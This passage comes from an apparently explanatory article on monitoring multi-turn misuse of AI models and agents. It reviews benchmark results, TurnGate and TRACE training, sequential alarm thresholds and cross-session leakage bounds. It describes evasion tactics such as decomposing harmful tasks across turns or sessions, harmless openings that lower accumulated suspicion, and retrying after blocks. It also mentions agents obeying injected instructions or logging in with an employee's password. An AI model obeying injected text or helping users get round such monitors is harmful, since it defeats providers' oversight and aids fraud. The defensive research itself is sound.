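| Everything so far | Agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Extracted passages | How suspicious they are | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |
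| User and tool messages | Chance of a harmful goal | 94.4 | 13.6 | Over budget | – |
| The same, with written reasoning | Chance of a harmful goal | 94.9 | 26.1 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| User, tool and agent messages | Agent's latest action | 93.7 | 34.2 | 73.2 | 62.2 |

The second and third monitors read the same record and differ mainly in whether they judge intent or actions. On decomposition attacks, they distinguished harmful trajectories from benign ones almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.960 for the intent monitor and 0.952 for the action monitor. On injection attacks, the intent monitor fell to 0.521, close to guessing, while the action monitor scored 0.985.

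The monitor scored near chance presumably because it detected the injected instructions but couldn't distinguish attacks that worked from attacks that failed. The benign injection trajectories contain the same kind of malicious instruction as the harmful ones, and the monitor flagged 63 percent of the benign ones even at its least sensitive setting. Its false-alarm rate would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where most trajectories contain no injected instruction. But a developer who wants to stop only the agents that obey such instructions needs a monitor that evaluates actions.

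On decomposition attacks, the 2025 monitor flagged 94.4 percent of harmful trajectories in the Oxford benchmark within a 10 percent budget. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it caught 58.8 percent and wrongly flagged 35.2 percent of benign dialogues. The underlying models and thresholds differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the benign examples probably account for much of the gap. The Oxford benchmark uses ordinary multi-step tasks, while Shen and colleagues chose benign dialogues that share technical vocabulary with the attacks. A developer whose customers include chemists and security researchers should expect results closer to those of Shen and colleagues.

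The monitors in the first and third rows both judge the agent's action, but only the one in the third row can read what came before. Adding this history raised the share of decomposition attacks flagged from 78.4 to 94.3 percent. The first figure is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads one message at a time, which suggests that most of these trajectories contain at least one agent message that looks suspicious by itself, such as the one in which the agent logs in with an employee's password. The benchmark is therefore only partly a test of aggregate harm, and the 16-point gain is better evidence about sequential monitoring than the 94.3 percent detection rate.

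### Early flags and refusals

In most configurations, recall on decomposition attacks was between 78 and 96 percent, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14 to 50 percent of harmful trajectories. Nearly all of the gap came from flags raised before the window, often on preparatory steps. Extract-and-evaluate had the best timing, with its first flag inside the window in just under half of harmful trajectories.

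Even these timing figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold to get the best timing on the test trajectories. When they set the threshold on separate trajectories instead, the share of decomposition flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Timing was much easier on injection attacks, because the agent obeys the injected instruction almost as soon as it reads it. The typical harm window is two messages long, the agent's announcement and its tool call. Monitors that judge only user and tool messages can't score in that window because it contains neither.

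The refusals caused more trouble. With most of the ten underlying models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the copies in which the agent refused at the point where it had originally begun to do harm. This was several times the 10 percent budget.

Early flags explain at least some of this. A copy is identical to its original until the agent refuses, so a monitor that flags the original at the drafted email must also flag the copy there, before the refusal. A developer could reduce these alarms by having the monitor wait until the agent commits to the harmful step, but would then have less time to respond.

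### How far the Oxford results carry

Smaller models may be good enough for some monitoring. On decomposition attacks, both monitors that read everything kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 when the underlying model had 2 billion parameters. But on injection attacks, the AUROC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter model.

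Gemma 4 wrote all of the agent's behaviour in the decomposition trajectories with access to the harmful goal. That could have left clues for a monitor, especially one running on Gemma 4 itself. The researchers rewrote 50 harmful trajectories without showing the model the goal, and the monitor they tested flagged 40, compared with 42 of the originals. They also tested monitors running on other models on the same trajectories, but neither check can rule out clues from other patterns in Gemma 4's writing.

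A larger limitation is that the main benchmark is fixed. Its attacks don't change when a monitor catches them, whereas a real attacker who is blocked can rephrase, reorder or start again. Pramod and colleagues accept that good performance on the benchmark gives no information about robustness to a deliberate adversary.

### How TurnGate learns when to stop

The Oxford monitors are general-purpose models given instructions. Shen and colleagues instead trained a model to pass or block the proposed answer at each turn. They treat this as a stopping problem, in which the monitor acts once and the value of acting depends on when it acts.

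Let $\eta$ be the turn at which the monitor first blocks, with $\eta=\infty$ if it never does, and let $t^*$ be the closure turn. The value of the monitor's behaviour in one conversation is:

$$V(\eta,t^*)=\begin{cases}u_{\text{ben}} & \text{benign, never blocked}\\ -c_{\text{fp}} & \text{benign, blocked}\\ u_{\text{hit}} & \text{harmful, } \eta=t^*\\ -c_{\text{early}}\,(1-\phi) & \text{harmful, } \eta<t^*\\ -c_{\text{miss}} & \text{harmful, } \eta>t^*\end{cases}$$

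The developer trains the monitor to maximize the average value, and chooses the rewards $u$ and penalties $c$. The partial credit for an early block is $\phi$, for example the turn of the block divided by the closure turn.

To train the monitor turn by turn, the researchers turn this value into a reward for each decision. Passing an answer before the closure turn earns $u_{\text{ben}}$, and passing the answer at the closure turn costs $c_{\text{miss}}$. A block earns or costs the amount in the formula. Here is how the rewards add up for the three-turn phishing conversation if $u_{\text{ben}}$ is 0.2 and the other rewards and costs are 1 (the numbers are invented):

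| Decisions | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Block at turn 1 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Pass, then block at turn 2 | 0.2 − 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Pass twice, then block at turn 3 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 | 1.40 |
| Pass all three | 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 | −0.60 |

With these numbers, letting the fraudster have the last piece scores slightly better than blocking at turn 1. A developer who disagrees with that ranking can raise $c_{\text{miss}}$ to 3, which lowers the bottom row to −2.60. The choice of weights therefore determines what kind of monitor training produces.

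Training starts from the small model Qwen3-4B and uses the MTID dialogues in two stages. The supervised stage splits each conversation into one example per turn, with the history, the new question, the proposed answer and the correct decision. Examples with larger rewards or penalties get more weight, so the closure turn can count for more than a turn the monitor routinely passes.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on recorded conversations. Each decision gets credit for its own reward and for part of what follows:

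$$\hat A_t=\hat R_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

$\hat R_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, rescaled so that different conversations are comparable, and $\gamma\lambda$ is the discount on later rewards. If we leave out the rescaling and set the discount to 0.9, the best sequence in the table gets a credit of 1 at turn 3, $0.2+0.9\times1=1.1$ at turn 2, and $0.2+0.9\times1.1=1.19$ at turn 1. The early passes get credit for making the well-timed block possible. Training then makes decisions with high credit more likely. It also limits the influence of any one large change in the monitor's probabilities and, as in RLHF, penalises movement away from the starting model.

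### What each stage of training adds

Shen and colleagues tested several forms of training on the same small model. The table gives the percentage of benign dialogues passed and the percentages of harmful dialogues missed, blocked early, or blocked exactly at the closure turn.

| Training | Benign passed | Missed | Early | Exact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, instructions only | 75.3 | 70.8 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
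| One label per conversation | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
| One label per turn, equal weights | 93.0 | 73.8 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| One label per turn, weighted | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| Weighted, then reinforcement learning (TurnGate) | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

The model trained on one label per conversation missed the fewest attacks but blocked nearly 40 percent of benign dialogues. It had learned which conversations were harmful but not when they became harmful, and most of its blocks came early.

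Shen and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that this model did worse than the turn-level methods "across the board". The model trained on equally weighted turns missed 73.8 percent of attacks and had a lower combined score on all three scales for early blocks. The monitor should pass most turns in the dataset, which may explain why equal weighting produced one that passed nearly everything. Labelling the closure turn helped a great deal only when training gave more weight to the most important decisions.

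Reinforcement learning then cut misses by 20.2 percentage points, with almost no change in benign dialogues. About 13 of those points became early blocks and 7 became blocks at the right turn. This is a clear gain for safety but a smaller one for timing, since TurnGate blocks about as many attacks too early as at the right turn.

TurnGate wrongly blocked 16.6 percent of benign dialogues. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer borderline cases, but a company serving chemists or security researchers could not accept a rate near that. The model needs little computing power. It fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, and limited trials with models up to four times its size showed no significant improvement.

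### New subjects and repeated attempts

Because MTID covers both chemistry and cybersecurity, the researchers could train TurnGate on one subject and test it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Benign passed | Missed | Exact |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 92.9 | 20.8 | 39.9 |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 86.3 | 50.3 | 26.9 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 97.4 | 11.8 | 42.0 |
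| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 73.9 | 41.2 | 32.8 |

Misses rose by about 30 points in both directions, though Shen and colleagues describe the loss as moderate and the transferred monitor still beat the alternatives they tried. Training on chemistry may therefore not be enough for a developer worried about biology, fraud or weapons.

The single-subject monitors also raised fewer false alarms, blocking 7.1 and 2.6 percent of benign dialogues on their own subjects, compared with 16.6 percent for the monitor trained on both. The test has only about 30 benign requests per subject, so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, a developer with several risky subjects might do well to try a separate monitor for each before training one for all of them.

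TurnGate also lowered attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other collections of harmful requests. Malware and hacking was one of the two exceptions, even though TurnGate was trained partly on cybersecurity. It also protected conversations with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and worked against a different automated attacker, though with smaller gains against that attacker.

The hardest test put TurnGate between a live model and the automated attacker. After a block, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. It succeeded on 26 percent of the harmful requests after one round of five attempts, and on just under 68 percent after five rounds. Against Intention Analysis, the best alternative shown, it succeeded on about 77 percent after five rounds.

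Simple repetition could produce most of this rise. If every round were an independent try with a 26 percent chance of success, the attacker would succeed within five rounds $1-0.74^5$ of the time, or about 78 percent. The actual rate was a little lower, presumably because some requests are harder than others. Each new route also starts from a history that omits the blocked attempt, so TurnGate can't take that attempt into account. TurnGate blocked 82.3 percent of harmful dialogues in time, but that figure is based on single recorded attempts and is a poor guide to how the monitor would do against an attacker who can keep trying.

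### A model that rates its own conversation

*TRACE*, the scheme for grading hostile conversations, has the model that answers the user write a short assessment of the conversation so far before each answer. The model first lists signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as gradual escalation, claims of authority and splitting up a task. It then makes the best case that the user is honest and the best case that the user is hostile, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it grades the conversation, and the grade determines how it should respond.

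| Grade | Conversation | Response |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer |
| 3 | Heading in a harmful direction | Answer with caution |
| 4 | Disguised request for something harmful | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

Writing out both interpretations is meant to keep the model from accepting the first one it generates. An honest user with a sensitive question may look suspicious until the model also considers the innocent explanation.

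The training data contain 4,000 hostile conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that are sensitive but harmless. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the assessments for the trained model to imitate. Reinforcement learning then used a reward of 1 for the correct grade, with penalties of 0.2 for a grade one step too high, 0.4 for one step too low and 1 for any larger error, so the model learned to treat underestimating a threat as worse than overestimating it. Other parts of the reward depended on naming the right signs and giving an answer that suited the correct response.

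Training with *TRACE* cut the average success rate of seven kinds of multi-turn attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9 percent to 14.5 percent. With the next-best defence, the attacks succeeded 31.4 percent of the time on average, and the model fully answered only 53.1 percent of harmless but sensitive questions. The model trained with *TRACE* fully answered 93.3 percent of them, about the same as before training. Two of the seven attacks were not used in training, and they succeeded against the trained model 20.0 and 19.2 percent of the time.

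The model also declined more often as the attacks went on. It answered normally in 97 percent of attack conversations at the first turn, but by the seventh it declined in 76 percent. In ordinary conversations, it almost never reported signs of manipulation at any turn. The assessment adds about 250 tokens to each turn of an ordinary conversation and about 690 to a turn the model declines.

These are good results for a model that has to judge and answer at once, but the attacks build towards an answer that is harmful on its own, which the scale can place at grade 4 or 5. Three calm questions about web development might never rise above grade 1. The model also writes its assessment before the answer, so the grade can't depend on what the answer reveals.

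Using one model to both assess the conversation and answer it adds another risk, because an attacker who misleads the assessment also gets the answer. *TRACE* acknowledges that someone who knows the format could try to manipulate the written reasoning or word requests to avoid the eleven signs.

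## Setting the alarm threshold

An alarm threshold that seems strict for a single turn can produce a lot of false alarms over a whole conversation.

### Repeated looking

Suppose a monitor has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm at each turn of a benign conversation. If the turns are independent, the probability of no alarm in 20 turns is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent, so about 18 percent of benign 20-turn conversations are falsely flagged. For benign agent runs of 100 turns, about 63 percent are falsely flagged.

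A monitor's results on successive turns are not independent, because each check covers mostly the same text as the last. With a 1 percent false alarm rate per turn, a monitor that gave the same result on all 20 turns of a conversation would flag 1 percent of harmless conversations. If it never raised more than one false alarm in the same conversation, it would flag 20 percent. A developer who doesn't know how much the false alarms overlap has to limit the rate to 0.05 percent per turn to ensure that at most 1 percent of harmless 20-turn conversations are flagged. But that limit also makes harmful conversations harder to catch, and the developer has to know the maximum conversation length in advance.

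*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example from outside misuse detection, in which eight language models looked for the first false step in solutions to physics problems. In one test the models judged each solution step by step, and any flagged step counted as a flag on the whole solution. The best model flagged about 3 percent of the error-free solutions, and the worst about 82 percent. On average the models also missed slightly more errors than when they read the complete solution once (42 percent against 38). Part of that difference may be because a model judging one step could not see the later ones.

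### The likelihood ratio

Instead of judging each turn afresh, a monitor can accumulate evidence. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores so far would be in a harmful conversation and in a benign one:

$$\Lambda_t=\frac{p_{\text{harm}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{benign}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_t$ are the monitor's scores at turns 1 to $t$. Suppose, in an invented example, that the monitor gives a high score to two thirds of the turns in harmful conversations and one third of the turns in benign ones. A high score is then twice as likely in a harmful conversation as in a benign one, so its ratio is 2. A low score is half as likely, so its ratio is ½. If the turns are independent, the developer can multiply the ratios, so two high scores and a low one give $2\times2\times\tfrac12=2$.

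Conversations are likely to break that assumption. If a user writes one suspicious sentence at turn 2, a monitor that rereads everything may give high scores at turns 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying the ratios for those turns would count the same sentence three times. The correct ratio for turn 4 compares the probabilities of that turn's score given the earlier scores, and a developer needs far more data to estimate this ratio.

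### Wald's test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that uses the likelihood ratio with two thresholds. If the ratio rises to the upper threshold, $A$, the test ends with a verdict of "harmful". If it falls to the lower one, $B$, the verdict is "benign". Otherwise the test continues. For a false-alarm probability $\alpha$ and a miss probability $\beta$, the thresholds are approximately

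$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With a false alarm rate $\alpha$ of 1 percent and a miss rate $\beta$ of 5 percent, the sequential probability ratio test's upper and lower thresholds for the likelihood ratio are 95 and about 0.05. When the observations are independent and follow one of two known distributions, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

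Wald's test treats a conversation as harmful or benign from beginning to end. In the invented example, five low scores in a row bring the ratio down to 1/32, which is below the lower threshold, so the test ends. An attacker could ask five harmless questions and then make harmful requests that the test no longer checks. A misuse monitor can remove the lower threshold, but a harmless opening still helps the attacker, because after ten low scores it takes ten high ones to bring the ratio back to 1.

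### CUSUM

E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, published in 1954, is meant for a change that happens partway through. It uses the logarithm of each turn's likelihood ratio, $Z_t$, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_0=0,\qquad S_t=\max(0,\,S_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. With base-2 logarithms, each high score in the example adds 1 and each low score subtracts 1. After ten low scores, the CUSUM is still at 0, and three high scores raise it to 3. An ordinary running total would be at −10 after the low scores and need 13 high scores to reach 3. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) equivalently describes $S_t$ as the largest total over all possible starting points. The developer therefore doesn't need to know when the user turned to the harmful goal.

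*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to multi-turn attacks on language models. It converts the estimated risk at each turn to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds up the results. Subtracting only the average does not ensure that the total stays near zero in a benign conversation, though the paper assumes it will. Suppose each benign turn scores 1 above or 1 below the average with equal probability. Because the total can't go below zero, some of the falls don't count, and the total averages about 3 after 20 turns and 7.5 after 100. A true log-likelihood ratio avoids this problem because its average on benign turns is negative. A developer who uses ordinary risk scores can get the same effect by subtracting somewhat more than the benign average.

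CUSUM controls the average time to a false alarm, but most developers care about the false-positive rate per conversation, which also depends on the conversation's length. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), a physics paper, reviews the classic result that CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case among rules with the same average time to a false alarm, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed. If false alarms come at a constant rate of one per 1,000 turns, about 2 percent of 20-turn conversations and 18 percent of 200-turn agent runs will have at least one.

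Many change detectors also learn what is normal from the start of the same stream, but this can fail. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies reasoning rather than misuse, found that scores declined from the first turn, even in the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour. One detector's long warm-up prevented it from raising an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A CUSUM that used turns 1 to 30 as its baseline did better, catching most large changes in artificial data within three turns. That baseline would still be useless for a phishing conversation that ends at turn 3, so a misuse monitor has to learn what is normal from other people's conversations.

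### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that cannot grow on average while the conversation is benign. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, formally defines it as a measure that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 in the benign case, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. The likelihood ratio is an e-process. In the invented example, a benign turn doubles it with probability ⅓ and halves it with probability ⅔, so the average multiplier is $\tfrac13\times2+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=1$.

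This is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever holding $1,000 is at most one in a thousand. If it were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching $1,000 and come out ahead on average, and the game would not be fair. Ville's inequality states this for any e-process $E_t$ on a benign conversation:

$$\Pr\big(E_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big)\le\alpha$$

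A developer can therefore set the threshold at $1/\alpha$ and check it after every turn, and the false-positive rate will stay at or below $\alpha$ however long the conversation lasts.

The turns don't have to be independent, but the developer has to know how benign scores behave given the earlier turns. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which uses an e-process to detect the theft of a model through compromised servers, states two requirements for its guarantee. The monitoring period must have the same distribution of prompts and the same model, hardware and serving software as the calibration period, and the calibration data must come from a time when nothing was wrong. A chat provider may not meet the first requirement, because its prompts change with the news and the school year and its model changes with every update.

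### An alarm that comes too late

If the developer wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent, the threshold is 1,000. If every turn of a harmful conversation doubles the evidence, it reaches 512 at turn 9 and 1,024 at turn 10, when the monitor raises the alarm. If the conversation ends at turn 5, the evidence has reached only 32, and the user gets the last piece before any alarm. Doubling at every turn is optimistic. In the invented example, a third of the harmful turns get low scores, and the alarm takes 30 turns on average.

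The developer could look for a stronger signal. To reach 1,000 by turn 5, each turn has to multiply the evidence by about 4. To reach it by turn 3, each turn has to multiply it by 10. This requires a better monitor, which takes more training data and computing power. Decomposition also limits how much a better monitor can help, since an attacker can choose early questions that honest users ask just as often. Those questions have a ratio near 1, so nearly the whole factor of 1,000 might have to come from the closure turn. A better rule for adding up evidence won't make up for a weak signal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites lower bounds on the detection delay of any detector, and CUSUM already approaches them when false alarms are rare.

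Another option is to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. With a threshold of 32, the monitor would stop the conversation at turn 5, but the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate would rise from 0.1 to 3.1 percent. Over a million benign sessions, that means up to 31,250 false alarms instead of 1,000.

The developer could also carry over evidence from the user's earlier sessions. A user who ended the last session at 32 would reach 1,024 at turn 5 of the next one. This would require linking the sessions and keeping a record of suspicion about many innocent people, and the 0.1 percent limit would apply to each user's whole history instead of each session.

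### When misuse is rare

The table shows how many alarms a monitor with a fixed recall of 95 percent would raise at different false-positive rates on a hypothetical service with a million sessions, 100 of them harmful.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
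| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The first row uses the 10 percent budget from the Oxford benchmark. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is more common in that benchmark than in the real world. A team that can review about 1,000 sessions per million needs a rate near 0.1 percent.

Recall would probably fall below 95 percent with a stricter threshold. If it fell to 40 percent at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, the team would review about 1,000 innocent sessions to find 40 harmful ones. Recall at a 10 percent false-positive rate gives little information about recall at a lower one, so the developer has to measure it at the rate the service will use.

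How to interpret a score also depends on how common misuse is. In a benchmark where half the conversations are harmful, a correct score of "99 percent likely to be harmful" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In a service where one session in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of harm of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1 percent. Even with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, there is a 91 percent chance that the session is innocent.

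### Thresholds from recorded conversations

A simpler approach is to run the monitor on recorded benign conversations and note the highest score each one reaches. The developer then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these conversations would have triggered an alarm. This accounts for checking the score repeatedly during a conversation, because a conversation triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold. It also works no matter how the turns depend on each other.

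Conformal risk control adds a correction for the limited number of recordings. Suppose there are $n$ benign conversations, and $k$ of them would trigger an alarm at a given threshold. For a permitted false-positive rate $\varepsilon$, the developer chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

The added 1 accounts for the next conversation, which might score higher than any of the recorded ones. With 9,999 recordings and a limit of 0.1 percent, at most nine recordings may trigger an alarm. No threshold satisfies the formula at that limit with fewer than 999 recordings.

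The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of recordings the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce too high a rate. A stricter method uses an upper confidence bound, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small, chosen share of possible sets. It usually needs more recordings and gives a less sensitive threshold.

Both methods assume that the recorded and future conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Near-copies of the same conversation don't count as separate evidence, so the benign dialogues in TurnGate's test set would be a poor basis for a threshold.

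### E-valuator

A single threshold on the score does not account for how the score developed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) combines the likelihood ratio with a threshold set from recordings. The method is meant to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer, so a false alarm in the paper's tests stops a run that would have succeeded.

The method needs recorded runs with a score for each step and a label for the outcome, and it splits them into two parts. On one part, it trains a simple classifier for each step $t$ to predict success from all the scores so far. It then converts the predicted probability of success, $\hat g_t$, into an estimated likelihood ratio:

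$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the share of recorded runs that succeeded. If 90 percent succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 50 percent chance of success, the ratio is $1\times9=9$ in favour of failure. Because the classifier uses the whole sequence of scores, it can learn to give less weight to three high scores that usually come from the same evidence.

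On the other part of the data, the method finds the highest ratio that each successful run reached and uses an upper confidence bound to set the threshold. It doesn't use $1/\alpha$ as the threshold, because Ville's inequality applies to the exact ratio and $\hat M_t$ is an estimate. A variant of Ville's threshold exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. The table shows the results for one of these datasets, whose questions require several facts, with a permitted rate of 40 percent.

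| Rule | False alarms (%) | Failing runs caught (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw score, no calibration | 60 | 84 |
| Variant of Ville's threshold | 41 | 84 |
| Recorded threshold on the raw score | 12 | 36 |
| E-valuator | 31 | 78 |

Making the score an accurate probability would not solve the problem. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, 99 percent of runs get a score of 0.005 for their chance of success, and the rest get 0.5. Both scores are correct. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would still end about half of the runs that would have succeeded, rather than the 1 percent that the threshold might suggest, because so few runs succeed overall.

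A few hundred recorded runs were enough in these experiments. Setting a threshold that limits false alarms to 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would require at least 2,995 benign runs, and the classifiers also need harmful examples. Sadhuka and colleagues tested only mathematics and question answering, and mention harmful trajectories as a possible future use.

### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

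*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) included harmful conversations in its comparison of four methods. Two used a single threshold, one set by conformal risk control and the other set with a confidence bound. The other two were versions of E-valuator, one with a threshold of $1/\alpha$ and the other with a threshold from recordings. All four received the same scores and calibration data.

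| Data | What the monitor followed | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A model trained to grade each step |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Multi-turn conversations in which people attacked a model | Llama Guard's probability of "safe" after each turn |
| FineHarm | Single-turn answers, token by token | A small model trained on this dataset |

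The false-alarm rates stayed within the limits, except that the $1/\alpha$ version of E-valuator exceeded the 5 and 10 percent limits on Mistral's solutions. This fits the earlier evidence that Ville's guarantee can fail when the ratios are estimated.

The version of E-valuator with a recorded threshold caught the most failures in the multi-turn conversations, while the single thresholds caught the most on FineHarm. The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier on all three datasets, and did so about halfway through the incorrect mathematics solutions. But the measure of delay, like the one in *StepShield*, includes only the failures that a monitor caught. It also measures how much of the conversation had passed when the alarm came, not whether the alarm came before the closure turn.

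Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on MATH. With a 30 percent limit, E-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run, while every alternative, including a single recorded threshold, took at least 6.8. The two groups used different models to write and grade the solutions. If the later group's grader produced clearer scores, a sequential test would have helped less, though neither group tested this. A developer could reasonably start with a single threshold and switch to E-valuator only if it catches more on the service's own conversations.

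The source of the score mattered more than the rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but none reached 80 percent on the multi-turn conversations, where the score came from Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics grader with the model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation. At a 30 percent false-alarm limit, this reduced the share of errors caught from over 90 percent to around 50 percent.

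These results may not hold for aggregate harm, because the labels in the multi-turn data record whether an attack succeeded, and many of the conversations may contain an answer that is harmful by itself. The lowest false-alarm limit that Schirmer and colleagues discuss is 5 percent, which would allow almost 50,000 false alarms in the service with a million sessions. The rules could rank differently at a limit of 0.1 percent.

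### When users or traffic change

Exchangeability is hard to justify after deployment because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, tools feed results back into the conversation, and model updates alter the answers (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*).

If attackers adapt, recall may fall, but the limit on false positives still holds because it concerns only benign conversations. Schirmer and colleagues show that a developer can calibrate for misses instead, by choosing the least sensitive threshold that still catches, say, 95 percent of recorded attacks. This takes as few as 19 recorded attacks. The guarantee then depends on future attacks resembling the recorded ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them different.

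The false alarm rate can exceed its limit when honest users change how they use the system. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to give a 1 percent false alarm rate on five-turn chats, and customers then start running agents for 50 turns. If false alarms are independent and equally likely at every turn, the rate per run rises to about 9.6 percent. Separate thresholds for chats and agent runs would help, but each needs its own recordings.

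Even in stable traffic, the limit applies to the average session. A chemist who asks similar questions every day may trigger an alarm every day, and someone whose request is blocked may rephrase it and trigger another. A thousand false alarms could affect a thousand people once each or fifty people twenty times each.

Xie recommends applying change detection to the monitor's own scores. If the scores shift, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantee and rebuild it with new data. The number of alarms gives a rough check, since almost all of them are false when misuse is rare. At a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, the service with a million sessions would expect about 1,100 alarms, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 33. A jump to 1,400 after a model update would mean something had changed, and people could review a sample of the alarms to find out what.

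The developer can rebuild the threshold from recent traffic without labelling all of it. Among 9,999 recent sessions, about one would be harmful. At worst, that session would use up one of the nine permitted alarms and make the threshold slightly stricter than necessary.

A fall in recall is much harder to notice. If the monitor went from catching 95 of the 100 harmful sessions to catching 50, there would be only 45 fewer alarms, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The developer has to keep testing the monitor with new attacks to detect such a fall.

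## Following one user across sessions and accounts

A user can ask the three phishing questions in three separate sessions and combine the answers on his own computer. Even a perfect session monitor would not detect this, because no single session contains enough to build the site, so none reaches a closure turn.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much separate sessions help an attacker. They split two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into parts and gave the parts to nine models in one message, over several turns of one session, or each in a new session. A run succeeded if the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist. Across 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7 percent with one message, 26 percent within one session and 37.4 percent with separate sessions.

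The effect varied a lot between models. Separate sessions made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol never produced any part of a phishing kit or an incendiary device. The researchers accessed all nine models through GitHub Copilot, so Copilot's own safeguards may have affected the results.

A stateful defence keeps evidence about one user across sessions. Without one, a provider can limit the information a user collects only by limiting every answer, a tradeoff that has been analysed mathematically.

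### How leakage adds up over many answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by what a user learns. The user wants the answer to a forbidden question and starts with some belief about it. Let $p_0$ be the probability the user gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and $p_h$ the probability afterwards. The impermissible leakage is

$$p_h\,\ln\frac{p_h}{p_0}$$

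If the probability rises from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is $0.9\times\ln 9$, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the user still doesn't know the answer.

A provider can put a censorship mechanism between the model and the user to change or withhold answers. The expected leakage, $L$, is the average leakage over all the answers the mechanism might return. A mechanism meets the $(k,\epsilon)$ condition if $k$ answers together never have an expected leakage above $\epsilon$:

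$$\sup_{p_0\in\Phi,\;q_1,\dots,q_k} L(p_0;\,q_1,\dots,q_k)\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the worst case, here over every set of $k$ questions and every starting belief in a collection $\Phi$.

Checking every set of questions is impractical, and a mechanism that sees one session at a time doesn't know which questions came before. It can only apply a fixed limit to each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most

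$$k\epsilon + D$$

where $D$ measures how much the answers depend on each other. Suppose $D$ is zero and the provider wants the total to stay below 1. If a user might collect 20 answers, each may leak at most 0.05.

The paper's example of such a mechanism is randomised response, which returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank. To stay within the limit, $t$ has to be the permitted leakage per answer divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer, capped at 1. The table assumes invented values of 1 for the total limit and 0.5 for the leakage of the most revealing answer.

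| Answers a user might collect | Limit per answer | Chance of a real answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
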